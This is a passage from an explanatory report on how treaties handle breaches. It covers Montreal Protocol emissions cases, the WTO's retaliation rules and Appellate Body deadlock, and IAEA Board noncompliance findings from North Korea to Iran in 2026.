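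The parties' restraint could be seen as shielding China or as tact that worked. Air samples can point to a province, but they do not show who ran the factory or whether officials knew. China had cooperated to some extent, and a formal accusation might have ended that. But the *Nature* papers and the press had already named China, so the parties had less need to do so.

A similar problem with HFC-23, a by-product of making the coolant HCFC-22, has lasted much longer. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin put unexplained emissions in 2023 at between 9,600 and 13,300 tonnes. A tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century, so these emissions were equivalent to at least 142 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Protocol's scientific panel estimated that 30–50% of the unexplained emissions came from eastern China.

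In 2025 one delegation proposed asking the panels for more detail on the discrepancy in eastern China. After a long argument, delegates removed the reference to the region from the decision. China said it was working with scientists to find the sources and asked why other parties were not investigating their own emissions. In November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties encouraged each other to share their measurements voluntarily and requested more analysis.

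The obligation for HFC-23 is also less strict, because parties need only destroy by-product HFC-23 "to the extent practicable", whereas they had to stop producing CFC-11 altogether. Even with perfect emissions measurements, parties could dispute whether a plant could practicably have destroyed more.

### Israel reports itself

Israel's excess HCFC consumption in 2024 is a more typical case for the Committee. Israel consumed 4.33 ODP tonnes against a limit of 1.60. It reported the excess itself in September 2025 and explained that an emergency order of November 2023 had lifted import limits for defence and life-saving medical uses during the war. It said some cooling systems in those sectors had no workable substitute.

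The Committee asked for a plan by 31 March 2026, and Israel delivered one a day early. In July its representatives told the Committee that consumption in 2025 was 0.47 tonnes, far below the limit. The members from Lebanon and Saudi Arabia stayed out of the presentation and the discussion. The Committee then sent the November 2026 meeting a draft decision that would note the plan "with appreciation", monitor Israel's progress and caution it about item C. The caution is worded almost the same as the one for Saint Vincent, although Israel had cited a war and Saint Vincent a tourist boom.

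A rule like the tuna commission's would have deducted Israel's excess of 2.73 tonnes from its later limits of about 1.6 tonnes a year, wiping out more than a full year's allowance. Under the Protocol, Israel repays nothing. That seems reasonable for a small, temporary excess that the government admitted. But it also lets a party exceed its limit one year, comply the next and keep whatever it gained, provided it explains itself.

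### Does the Protocol work because it is gentle?

Scholars have drawn opposite lessons from treaties like this one. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes set out what became known as the managerial school. They argued that governments generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, because they can avoid terms they dislike during negotiation and because reconsidering each obligation whenever it becomes inconvenient would take considerable effort. In their view, breaches mostly come from vague wording, a lack of money or administrative capacity, or the time it takes to change an economy. They concluded that treaties should rely on reporting, discussion and help, because penalties fix none of these problems.

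George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They agreed that compliance was high and penalties rare, but objected that states choose which treaties to sign and may prefer ones that ask for little more than they would do anyway. They defined the depth of cooperation as the difference between what a treaty requires and what states would have done without it. A deeper treaty gives states more reason to cheat, so it needs a stronger threat of penalties.

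The example in the previous section illustrates this. A violator there gained 5 from a breach and lost 8 if the other parties punished it. If the treaty demanded nothing new, the gain would be 0 and every state would comply without a penalty. If it demanded twice as much and the gain rose to 10, a certain penalty of 8 would no longer deter a breach. A ranking based only on the number of breaches would put the treaty that demanded nothing new first.

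The Protocol doesn't fit either school well. The parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, which many of them would not have done alone. But the Protocol required less of some important members than it seemed to. The United States, for example, had little reason to cheat. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring well over $1 trillion in long-run benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancers, even if no other country took part.

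The Multilateral Fund directly reduced developing countries' incentive to breach the protocol. If the fund covers a state's full cost of complying, the state saves nothing by breaching, and the parties need no penalty to deter it. The parties agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027–29, of which $335 million is unspent money from earlier years. Managerial scholars can fairly claim the fund as a success for assistance. Their critics can answer that a payment that stops when a state fails to comply works much like a fine, as the terms offered to Russia show.

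The individual cases divide in the same way. Saint Vincent fits the managerial account well, but Israel fits it only partly, because its government lifted the import limits on purpose. In the CFC-11 case, producers broke the law for profit, and it took outside exposure to bring emissions down. A managerial scholar would call that exposure transparency, while an enforcement scholar would call it a sanction. HFC-23 is a harder test for the gentle approach, because the parties have requested reports on it since 2023 and the gap between reported and measured emissions is still unexplained. The gap opened around 2015, when a UN scheme that paid factories to destroy the gas ended, though the Protocol's technical panel considers any link speculative.

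The Protocol's good compliance record is also based on governments' own reports. Scientists discovered both the CFC-11 and HFC-23 problems by sampling the air, not from any party's annual figures.

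## How does the WTO authorize retaliation?

The World Trade Organization relies on governments to bring cases against each other. Unlike the Ozone Secretariat, it has no staff who compare each country's figures with its limits and open a case. Exporters usually notice a new tariff quickly, and their government can then file a complaint. If that government wins and the loser does not comply, it can ask for permission to retaliate, normally by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Other members can hardly block this permission, so authorization is almost automatic, whereas many treaties leave it to a vote.

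### When the accused had a veto

In 1995, the WTO took over from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty. GATT's members could jointly rule on a complaint and, if the breach was serious enough, let the injured country suspend "concessions", the tariff cuts and other trade benefits it had promised. Each stage needed a consensus that included the accused country, so a government could block a ruling against itself. According to *Arrested Norm Development*, the European Economic Community (EEC), a forerunner of the EU, admitted in 1988 that this might seem "illogical".

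GATT's members authorized retaliation only once, in a dispute over US limits on dairy imports. In 1951 they found that the limits broke the agreement, but advised the injured countries to give the United States time. A year later the limits were still in force, and the Netherlands asked to cap its imports of American wheat flour at 57,000 tonnes for 1953. According to GATT's *Summary Record of the Tenth Meeting* (1952), India wanted to avoid any charge that "one law applied to big countries and another to smaller ones". Denmark wanted countermeasures to be possible, but warned of "legalised economic warfare".

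A working party set the cap at 60,000 tonnes, slightly milder than the Dutch proposal. Vidigal (2025), in *Not So Member-driven After All*, notes that the United States, the accused party, abstained when the members adopted the decision, and its lack of objection allowed the authorization to pass. The Netherlands never used the authorization, although it was seeking another renewal two years later, according to *G.A.T.T. Authorises Retaliation* (The Press, 1954).

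By the 1980s, accused governments did object. The United States blocked a Canadian request to retaliate over a petroleum tax. In June 1989, it also blocked, for the fifth time, a ruling against its procedures for patent disputes (Raghavan, 1989, *U.S. Blocks Adoption of Panel Ruling Against Its Trade Law*). When the EEC blocked a ruling on its oilseed subsidies, the United States announced 200% tariffs on European white wine and other goods.

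Before the WTO was created, the United States was increasingly using its own laws to decide which countries had broken trade rules and to punish them. Vidigal cites a US negotiator's recollection that ending this practice was a major aim of all the other governments in the talks that created it. The resulting system prohibited members from retaliating without authorization and made that authorization nearly automatic.

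### From complaint to retaliation

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* sets out the procedure. The Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) is a political body made up of all WTO members. The people who judge the cases serve as individuals, and governments may not instruct them.

| Step | Who acts | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | The governments in dispute | 60 days |
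| Panel ruling | Normally three panelists picked for the case | 6 months, or 9 at most |
| Appeal on points of law | Three of the Appellate Body's seven members | 60 days, or 90 at most |
| Compliance | The losing government | Up to about 15 months |
| Arbitration over the amount of retaliation | The original panel, if available | 60 days after the compliance deadline |
| Authorization | The DSB | At the winner's request |

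The DSB normally decides by consensus, which means that a proposal passes if no member at the meeting formally objects. For the main steps of a dispute, the Understanding reverses this rule, so a proposal passes unless every member present agrees to reject it. This reverse consensus applies to creating a panel, adopting its report, adopting an appeal ruling and authorizing retaliation. To stop any of these steps, the loser would have to persuade the winner to vote against its own interests. Reverse consensus is therefore a much stronger default than Kyoto's, which three-fourths of the parties can override.

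A loser that cannot comply at once gets a "reasonable period of time" to do so. If the two sides disagree about whether it has complied, the dispute goes back to the original panel where possible. If the loser misses the deadline, it must negotiate over compensation when the winner asks, but it does not have to provide any. If they reach no deal within 20 days, the winner can request permission to retaliate. The loser can challenge the proposed amount of retaliation before an arbitrator, whose decision is final.

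Governments choose whether to start a case, however. They must first judge for themselves whether it would be "fruitful". They can shield an ally or avoid angering a large customer by not suing, without having to defend a vote. Only the governments that brought a case can retaliate, even if the breach also harmed others.

The two sides can also agree to wait. In July 2026, a panel issued its report on China's complaint about Turkish measures on electric vehicles. That November, both governments asked for more time to seek a solution, and the DSB postponed the report until 17 December, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

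### Retaliation equal to the harm

The retaliation must be "equivalent" to the harm. If an illegal import ban costs a country's exporters $100 million in sales a year, that country may block about $100 million a year in imports from the offender. The winning country chooses the products, and the arbitrator checks that the total is right. Subsidy disputes use a separate standard, based on the subsidy's adverse effects.

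This keeps the penalty proportionate, but it may not deter a breach because the arbitrator measures the victim's loss, not the violator's gain. In the earlier example, the violator gained 5 from a breach. If the victim lost only 3, retaliation worth 3 would leave the violator 2 ahead.

Retaliation also begins late. Brewster (2011), in *The Remedy Gap*, points out that it applies only to breaches that continue after the case is over. The timetable allows about 29 months from the first request for consultations to the compliance deadline: two for consultations, twelve for the panel and appeal, and fifteen to comply. A government that gains 5 a year from breaking a rule could lose the case, comply on the last day and keep about 12 without facing retaliation.

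### Airbus, Boeing and Antigua

In their dispute over aircraft subsidies, the United States and the EU could each hurt the other's economy. The United States won the right to put tariffs on about $7.5 billion of European goods a year over support for Airbus (Corry 2026, *US Government imposes 180 day pause on aircraft import tariffs*). The EU won its own case over support for Boeing, and in 2020 it placed tariffs on €3.7 billion of American goods (Corry 2026, *EU extends tariff waiver on US aircraft and parts*). Both sides suspended their tariffs in 2021 under a five-year truce.

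Retaliation helped produce a truce here, but the dispute over subsidies has continued. In June 2026 the EU's investment bank announced a €3 billion loan for Airbus's research. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, complained in October that he had received no details and that the loan created "substantial uncertainty". The EU replied that it remained "fully committed" to the 2021 deal, according to Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026). It had agreed that summer to extend the suspension of its tariffs.

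Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state of about 81,000 people, was in a much weaker position against the United States. In 2003 it complained about American restrictions on foreign gambling websites. Its government said its gambling industry had once employed more than 4,000 people but now employed fewer than 500, according to Managing IP's *WTO agrees Antigua and Barbuda can ignore US IP rights*.

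Antigua won, and the two governments then argued over the amount. InformationWeek's *Antigua wins another round in online gambling fight with U.S* reported that Antigua claimed $3.4 billion, while the United States put the loss at $500,000. In December 2007 the arbitrator settled on $21 million a year. Antigua's claim, about $42,000 per resident, was probably far too high. But the award was also low because the arbitrator did not count all of Antigua's losses from the gambling ban. It estimated what Antigua would have earned if the United States had complied, and the remaining breach concerned online betting on horse races.

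The award of up to $21 million a year was worth about $260 for each Antiguan and seven cents for each American. Tariffs would have been almost useless because Antigua buys too little for American exporters to notice lost sales, and its own shoppers would have paid more for imports. Under WTO rules, a winner should first retaliate in the same sector as the breach, but if that would be impractical or ineffective, it can retaliate in another sector or, in serious cases, under another agreement. The arbitrator let Antigua suspend American intellectual property rights up to the value of the award, so it could sell copies of American music or software without permission.

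In January 2013, the DSB formally authorized Antigua to retaliate against the US by suspending intellectual property protection (Intellectual Property Watch, *Antigua to retaliate against US by suspending IP rights protection*, 2013). Antigua had still not done so by June 2014 (Intellectual Property Watch, *Bark but no bite*, 2014). Wohl, in *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute*, thinks that such a right may give small countries more leverage but may be difficult and costly to manage. A government would have to put a value on each copy and stop selling at the authorized limit, and it might frighten off foreign investors.

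The United States planned to withdraw its promise to open its gambling market instead of changing its law. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) argued that once the withdrawal was complete, Antigua would no longer have a basis for retaliating. By September 2017, Antigua calculated that the United States owed it about $200 million and had offered about $2 million (New 2017, *US Misrepresentations Called Out By Antigua In Online Gambling Case At WTO*). But compensation is voluntary under the WTO's rules, so an unused right to retaliate does not become a debt.

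Governments and scholars have proposed several remedies for small states, but WTO members have adopted none of them. In 2002 Mexico suggested letting winners transfer their right to retaliate to another member. Antigua could then have sold its right to a large importer such as the EU, or perhaps to the United States itself, whose payment would have worked like a fine. The least-developed countries proposed collective retaliation, in which other members would join in. That would hurt a large offender more, but the members best able to hurt it would also risk their own trade, so the free-rider problem would return. Mandatory cash compensation would help the victim directly, but someone would still have to make the offender pay.

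### A penalty or a price?

Brewster (2013), in *Pricing Compliance*, argues that formal penalties can replace some of the damage that a ruling does to a state's reputation, whereas legal scholars usually assume that penalties add to it. If a state accepts the penalty, other governments may see that state as cooperative even though it has broken its promise. The penalty then acts as a price that the state can choose to pay to continue the violation.

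Suppose a state would gain 5 from a breach but lose 6 in trust, so it complies. A treaty then adds a formal penalty of 3. If the state would suffer both losses in full, it would lose 9 from a breach and has even more reason to comply. But if accepting the penalty reduces the loss of trust to 1, the state would lose only 4, which is less than the 5 it would gain, so the penalty has made the breach worthwhile.

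Brewster does not think this always happens. A penalty that removes the gain from a breach can convince others that the rule is mandatory. A penalty that only matches the harm, or covers only future harm, is more likely to work as a price, and WTO retaliation is limited in both ways. The tuna commission uses both kinds of penalty, since it deducts only the excess catch the first time but more than the excess if it happens again.

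Some economists of law would welcome a system that let countries breach an agreement if they paid for the harm. *Posner and Sykes Book Symposium* (Brewster, 2013) describes a major theme of Eric Posner and Alan Sykes's work as the idea that compliance is not always the best outcome. If a breach gains one country 5 and costs another 3, the first could compensate the second in full and still come out ahead. Retaliation is a poor form of compensation, though. When the EU raised tariffs in response to US subsidies to Boeing, the revenue did not go to Airbus, and European importers bore some of the cost.

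Vidigal argues that accepting retaliation does not entitle a WTO member to keep breaching its obligations, and that neither judges nor governments have treated retaliation as a satisfactory substitute for compliance. In 1955 a GATT working party turned down a proposal for permanent countermeasures because it would have made compensation as acceptable as compliance. Under the WTO's rules, retaliation is temporary, full compliance is preferable, and an unresolved case stays on the agenda of the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB).

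This is strong evidence about what the rules require, but Brewster's argument is about how other governments judge a state that breaks them, and the rules cannot determine that. Publicity also has limited effect. In November 2026 the United States was still submitting status reports on a dispute over Japanese steel that it had lost in 2001.

### An appeals body without members

Reverse consensus protects rulings but not the appointment of judges. The DSB appoints the Appellate Body's seven members by ordinary consensus for four-year terms, so any member can block a replacement. The United States blocked replacements as terms ran out. Since 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body has lacked the three members it needs to hear a case, and all seven seats are now empty. Howse notes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that the Biden administration did not reverse Donald Trump's policy.

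On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the DSB start filling the vacant seats on the Appellate Body. According to the WTO, the United States refused again. It argues that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Colombia's group replies that the rules require members to fill vacancies and that talks on reform are no reason to leave them open. Even if the American complaints are justified, the blockage affects every member, including those that had no part in the disputed rulings.

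The loser can block retaliation because the DSB cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending. If the loser appeals to a body that cannot sit, the appeal never ends and the DSB never adopts the report. No compliance deadline begins and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate, so in practice the loser has regained the veto it had under GATT.

The United States used this route in February 2026 to appeal a ruling against its clean-energy tax credits (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). The EU supports restoring the Appellate Body, but it has also appealed a ruling it lost to Indonesia, according to Third World Network.

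Once the DSB has adopted a ruling, the later steps still work. SUFE's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US* reports that the EU obtained permission to retaliate over American duties on Spanish olives at the same meeting where members failed for the 93rd time to start filling the Appellate Body's vacancies.

Some members have built a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, set up in 2020 under a WTO rule that lets governments agree to binding arbitration. Arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten hear the appeals, and the winning government can then seek authorization to retaliate in the usual way. When Cambodia joined in September 2026, the arrangement had 62 members accounting for 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). It covers only disputes between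 its members, which include the EU, China, Japan and Brazil but not the United States.

WTO members are also discussing whether to make panel reports final. This would end appeals to the Appellate Body, which has no judges, but nobody could then correct a panel's legal mistakes.

A new Brazilian case could test what remains of the WTO's dispute system. The United States has imposed extra duties of 25% and 12.5% on Brazilian goods under Section 301, the law behind much of its unilateral retaliation in the 1980s. Brazil asked for a panel in November 2026, and the United States objected, as any member may do at the first request. The DSB will have to create the panel if Brazil asks again at the next meeting, but the United States can still prevent authorized retaliation by appealing a ruling in Brazil's favor.

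## How does the IAEA Board decide on noncompliance?

Independent panelists decide whether a member broke the rules in a WTO dispute, but at the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, governments decide. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges parties without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, a system of accounting and inspections for checking whether nuclear material is going into weapons. When a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the 35 governments on the agency's Board of Governors choose whether to call the breach "noncompliance" and whether to report the state to the UN Security Council.

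### From the inspector to the Security Council

As written, Article XII.C of the IAEA's 1957 Statute works almost like an automatic trigger. Inspectors "shall report any non-compliance" to the Director General, who "shall thereupon" pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds that noncompliance occurred, it "shall" tell the state to remedy it and "shall" report the case to the Security Council, the UN General Assembly and all the agency's members. The Board can judge the facts, but it must report any noncompliance it finds.

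The standard safeguards agreement under the NPT is looser than the IAEA Statute. Paragraph 19 applies when the Board finds that the agency cannot verify that a state has diverted no nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors don't have to prove diversion, so the Board can make this finding about a state that keeps them out. The Board then "may" report the state, but it doesn't have to. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, points out that the Statute and the agreement seem inconsistent and that the Board has never adopted guidance on how to apply them. When the Board reported North Korea in 1993, it cited both.

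A breach goes through several officials before it reaches the Board. Most problems are minor, such as broken equipment, and inspectors usually raise them first with the plant's operator or the government. If that doesn't resolve the problem, the case goes to the deputy who runs the safeguards department and then to the Director General, who can take it to the Board or try to settle it quietly. In North Korea's case, inspectors first found a gap of 60 grams of nuclear material, below the 100 grams the agency counts as a discrepancy, and staff debated at length before telling the Director General.

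IAEA members have never agreed on a definition of noncompliance. The agency's glossary calls it a violation of a safeguards agreement, which does not distinguish a late form from a secret weapons programme. In 2003 the agency's lawyers advised Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, that he did not have to use the word in his reports. He wrote of Iran's "breaches" instead, because he did not want to help the United States press for an automatic report to the Security Council. The agency's staff avoided the word in later cases too, and left its use to the Board.

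The Board is a political body. Thirteen seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22 members for two years (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The Board tries to reach consensus and votes when it cannot. No member has a veto, and abstentions do not count against a resolution, so 17 votes out of 35 were enough to find Syria in noncompliance in 2011.

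An accused state can sit on the Board and vote on its own case. The Statute gives each Board member one vote and does not exclude a member whose conduct is under discussion. The Montreal Protocol's Implementation Committee, by contrast, does not let members take part in recommendations on their own cases. An IAEA member can lose its vote if it falls behind on its dues or the agency suspends its rights.

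Iraq was on the Board in 1991, when inspectors uncovered its secret nuclear programme. The United States worried that Iraq and its supporters would disrupt decisions, and the Security Council assigned inspections in Iraq to the Director General personally instead of to the agency. One extra vote would not have changed the outcome of any later contested vote on noncompliance, since even the closest, on Syria, passed by 11.

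### Eight cases

The table lists the cases since 1992. Findlay's study is the source for those up to 2011. Iraq is omitted because the Security Council had taken up that case before the Board acted. Times are approximate and run from the first report to the Board until its decision. Votes are given as for, against and abstaining.

| Case | What came to light | Time taken | Vote | Noncompliance? | Reported to the Security Council? |
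|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, 1992 | The former regime had separated 100 milligrams of plutonium | 1 day | None | Yes | Yes, for information |
| North Korea, 1993 | Undeclared plutonium work and refused inspections | 10 months | 28–2–4 | Yes | Yes |
| Libya, 2004 | A secret enrichment programme and weapon designs | 3 months | None | Yes | Yes, for information |
| South Korea, 2004 | Small laboratory experiments with uranium and plutonium | 10 weeks | None | No | No |
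| Egypt, 2005 | Undeclared material and facilities, with some work decades old | Weeks | None | No | No |
| Iran, 2005 | Undeclared enrichment and other nuclear work | 27 months | 22–1–12 | Yes | In February 2006, by 27–3–5 |
| Syria, 2011 | A destroyed building that was "very likely" a reactor | 3 years | 17–6–11 | Yes | Yes |
| Iran, 2025 | Unexplained uranium traces at undeclared sites | Several years | 19–3–11 | Yes | In September 2026, by 23–3–8 |

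North Korea's case came closest to the procedure in the Statute. Inspectors first visited in May 1992, and their samples showed that the country had separated plutonium at times it had not declared. North Korea then refused access to two suspected waste sites. In February 1993 the Board demanded access but did not mention noncompliance. North Korea announced in March that it was leaving the NPT, and on 1 April the Board found the country in noncompliance and reported the case.

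The Security Council only "called upon" North Korea to comply, because China objected to a demand. It imposed no sanctions until after the country's first nuclear test, in October 2006.

In Iran's case, the Board separated finding noncompliance from reporting it to the Security Council, two steps that the Statute joins. ElBaradei's first written report, in June 2003, listed several failures to declare nuclear material and facilities. The United States wanted an immediate finding of noncompliance, but Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran. In November 2004 Iran agreed to suspend enrichment on condition that the three countries would not support reporting it to the Council. The deal collapsed after a new Iranian president won office in 2005. That September the Board found Iran in noncompliance, but it did not vote to report the case until the following February, although under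 the Statute the Board "shall" report noncompliance. The Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006.

### Iran from 2025 to late 2026

Iran's second case took even longer. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) reports in *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* that in November 2022 the Board voted 26 to 2 to rebuke Iran for failing to cooperate with an investigation into its past nuclear work. The Board censured Iran twice more in 2024, the second time by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions, according to USIP's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*. None of these resolutions formally found Iran in noncompliance.

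On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran noncompliant for the first time in 20 years, Euronews (2025) reported. It did so because Iran had failed to explain uranium traces at several sites it had never declared as nuclear. According to PBS, Western officials suspected the traces could be further evidence of a secret weapons programme that lasted until 2003. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the finding.

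Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined in. Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer check a stockpile that had included 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Iran and the agency reached an arrangement to restart cooperation that September (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). Iran said it would suspend the arrangement after UN sanctions returned later that month under the separate snapback procedure.

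The dispute over old traces had become a larger one over access to the bombed sites. In June 2026 the Board demanded access and an account of the uranium, but it did not report Iran to the Council, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). The Board reported Iran on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the 2025 finding. In the resolution, which Al-Monitor (2026) quoted, the Board told the Director General to send its earlier resolutions to the Council as well. One of the 35 members could not vote because it was behind on its dues, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

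Iran's ambassador said safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", and its president offered inspections only as part of a wider agreement. Russia and China, which along with Niger had voted against the resolution, issued a joint statement with Iran saying the report had no legal basis. In *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Arms Control Association judged the Council unlikely to act, since Russia and China can veto its decisions. The earlier sanctions were already back in force, so the report could lead to fewer new measures than the one in 2006.

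### Did the Board spare allies?

South Korea and Egypt are the only states in the table that the Board did not find in noncompliance. Both were partners of the United States, and that partnership may have protected them. But both breaches involved small amounts of material, and both governments cooperated with inspectors once the cases were open. Board members may instead have based their decisions on the scale of each breach, its likely purpose and the government's openness.

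There is direct evidence that South Korea's alliance with the United States mattered. In August 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000, which the government said it had not authorised. Inspectors then learned of older work, including research on separating plutonium. Findlay reports that some US State Department officials did not want an ally treated like Iran, and that South Korea was said to be lobbying hard in Washington. John Bolton, a senior US official, suggested reporting South Korea, though some suspected he wanted to make it easier to report Iran. In the end the US ambassador told the Board that the violation was not worth reporting.

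Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the safeguards department at the time, thought that South Korea was clearly in noncompliance and that the Board's decision was at least partly political. South Korea had turned down requests to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003, so its openness came late. He also objected to the decision on Egypt. Inspectors had opened that case after finding undeclared work described in published scientific papers. Director General ElBaradei, himself Egyptian, reported "repeated failures" to declare material and facilities, but he blamed neglect and poor oversight and saw no evidence of a weapons programme.

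Romania's case makes it harder to believe that the Board applied consistent standards. Its new government voluntarily disclosed that the former communist regime had separated 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985, and invited inspectors. The amount was tiny and the government had already corrected the problem, yet the Board's chair described it as noncompliance and the Board reported it to the Council "for information purposes". By that standard, the Board should have treated South Korea the same way. The Board had used the same mild form of report for Libya earlier in 2004, so it could have recorded South Korea's breach without inviting sanctions.

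Part of the difference between the Romanian and South Korean cases has innocent explanations. Romania's government had little to lose from a finding, because the blame fell on its predecessor. The word "noncompliance" had also become more contentious by 2004, because some governments believed that using it would force the Board to send Iran's case to the Security Council. A finding against South Korea would have strengthened the argument for treating Iran the same way, which some Board members wanted and others feared.

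Libya's case supports the view that cooperation counted. Libya had poor relations with the United States, had pursued enrichment for more than a decade, and had obtained weapon designs. But it gave up the programme voluntarily and opened its sites. The Board still found Libya in noncompliance, but commended it in the same resolution, and Libya's cooperation softened the consequence.

Politics could also delay a case against a state that Western governments had no wish to protect, as happened with Syria. Israel destroyed a suspected Syrian reactor in September 2007, but the United States did not give the agency its evidence until April 2008. ElBaradei suspected that Western governments were holding back because they hoped to draw Syria away from Iran. A British adviser later told ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, that he could not "slay too many dragons at once".

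When the Board finally voted on Syria, support was much lower than it had been for North Korea or Iran. Findlay sees the falling totals as evidence that the Board had become more politicised. That is plausible, but the case against Syria was also less certain. Syria had cleared the site before inspectors arrived, and the agency could say only that the building was very likely a reactor. The Board's elected members also change, so different sets of governments cast the votes.

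The Board's record is not enough to determine exactly how much alliances mattered, because no close US ally has come before it with a large secret weapons programme and no US adversary has voluntarily reported a trivial lapse. The seriousness of the breach explains fairly well why North Korea, Iran and Syria fared worse than South Korea and Egypt, but not why South Korea fared better than Romania, which was probably due to politics.

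### The case for discretion

Findlay argues that nobody can make the process "machine-like and automatic". Many cases are ambiguous at first, and he thinks the Board and the agency's staff need room for diplomatic and technical solutions that the Statute's drafters did not foresee.

Discretion gives governments something to bargain with. Britain, France and Germany could offer to keep Iran away from the Security Council only because the Board was free to wait. In return, Iran suspended enrichment for several months. An automatic report in 2003 would have made that offer impossible, though it might also have brought pressure on Iran sooner. Governments similarly hoped that the mild report on Libya would encourage Iran and others to disclose undeclared nuclear work.

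The threat of a report can be enough to change a state's behavior. During a dispute over traces of highly enriched uranium, Egypt sent a letter accusing the agency of incompetence and bad faith. ElBaradei told Egypt's ambassador that unless the letter was withdrawn, he would give the Board a detailed account of Egypt's earlier failings. Egypt sent a conciliatory reply within days. ElBaradei could not have made this offer if he had been required to report everything.

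Another worry is that a formal finding will drive a state out of the NPT. ElBaradei feared that Iran would follow North Korea in leaving if the Board pushed too hard. Iran stayed, but it often responded to the Board by reducing access or expanding its programme. After the Board reported it in 2006, Iran stopped applying a protocol that gave inspectors wider access. After the 2022 rebuke, it began enriching uranium to 60% at its underground site at Fordow, and after the 2025 finding, it announced a new enrichment site. Iran may have wanted to take some of these steps anyway, but each vote gave it an occasion to act.

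Discretion takes time, which a government can use to hide evidence or continue its work. Olli Heinonen, a senior inspector who later ran the safeguards department, complained that postponing reports to the Board gave guilty states a chance to fix problems before the next inspection. A state may also cooperate just enough to keep the Board divided. In November 2004 the agency credited Iran with good progress in correcting its breaches, though Iran remained uncooperative on other matters. Findlay writes that Iran seemed to be "gaming" the system.

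### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

Goldschmidt wanted the Security Council to decide on a response before the next case arose. The Carnegie Endowment's *Containing Crises in the Nuclear Non-Pro Regime* (2006) announced his call for a generic, binding resolution that would take effect automatically. The resolution would name no country, so the Council could not base its response on which country was accused.

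In a longer study, Goldschmidt (2008) paired the resolution with a model protocol that would temporarily give inspectors more authority in a state found in noncompliance. The first consequence of a finding would therefore be closer inspection, which is easier to defend than automatic sanctions because it can help clear a state as well as incriminate it. The added authority would also help because the ordinary safeguards agreement relies on more cooperation than a state with something to hide is likely to give.

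Goldschmidt (2010) proposed a harsher rule for Iran alone. The Council would pass a resolution defining strong sanctions in advance, and they would begin without another vote if Iran produced highly enriched uranium, separated plutonium or gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. He admitted that such a preventive resolution had no precedent. All three triggers were fairly concrete events, so they would have left less to argue about than noncompliance does.

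Under the generic resolution, the 17 votes in 2011 to find Syria in noncompliance would have been enough to legally require it to accept closer inspection. Instead, Syria refused further access to the site, and the Security Council had still not acted by 2015. But some of the 11 governments that abstained might have voted against the finding if they had known it would have an immediate effect.

The Council did not adopt the generic resolution. Any of the five permanent members could have vetoed it, and they probably did not want to give up the chance to veto the same measures later for an ally. They had little to fear for themselves, because the NPT recognises them as nuclear-weapon states and the standard safeguards agreement does not bind them. Other governments faced a more direct risk, and Findlay observes that states avoid spelling out the consequences of noncompliance because the rules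 might one day apply to them.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, an Atlantic Council commentary revived the idea, urging the UN Secretary-General to ask for a generic resolution on withdrawal from the NPT, though Russia could have vetoed that resolution too.

Even if the Council had adopted Goldschmidt's plan, the Board would still have decided which states it covered. South Korea and Egypt would have faced no new measures, because the Board never found them in noncompliance. Governments that wanted to protect an ally would also have had more reason to oppose a noncompliance finding. ElBaradei had already avoided the word "noncompliance" when the only consequence at stake was a report.

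## Can the finding of a breach be kept out of politics?

Governments have several ways to stop a finding that would bring an automatic penalty on an ally. In the invented chemical treaty, the allies of a party that produced 1,200 tonnes against a limit of 1,000 could try to keep certain inspectors off the team, withhold their share of the budget or refuse to share satellite images of the factory. They could also argue the evidence was too weak, press for a report that blamed nobody, or keep the report secret.

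A treaty can close off most of these routes in advance. An official who answers to no single government can appoint inspectors from several regions for fixed terms. The parties can agree on a budget formula that runs for years. If the inspectors own their instruments, they depend less on what governments choose to share. The treaty can set a written standard of proof, so that inspectors know how sure they must be and governments can't ask for more certainty when the accused is a friend. It can also empower inspectors to name a violator and require them to publish their findings.

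Four existing bodies have some of these protections, and none has them all.

| Body | Main source of facts | What it can conclude | Who decides what follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban treaty organization | Its own sensors | How closely an event fits set criteria | Each state |
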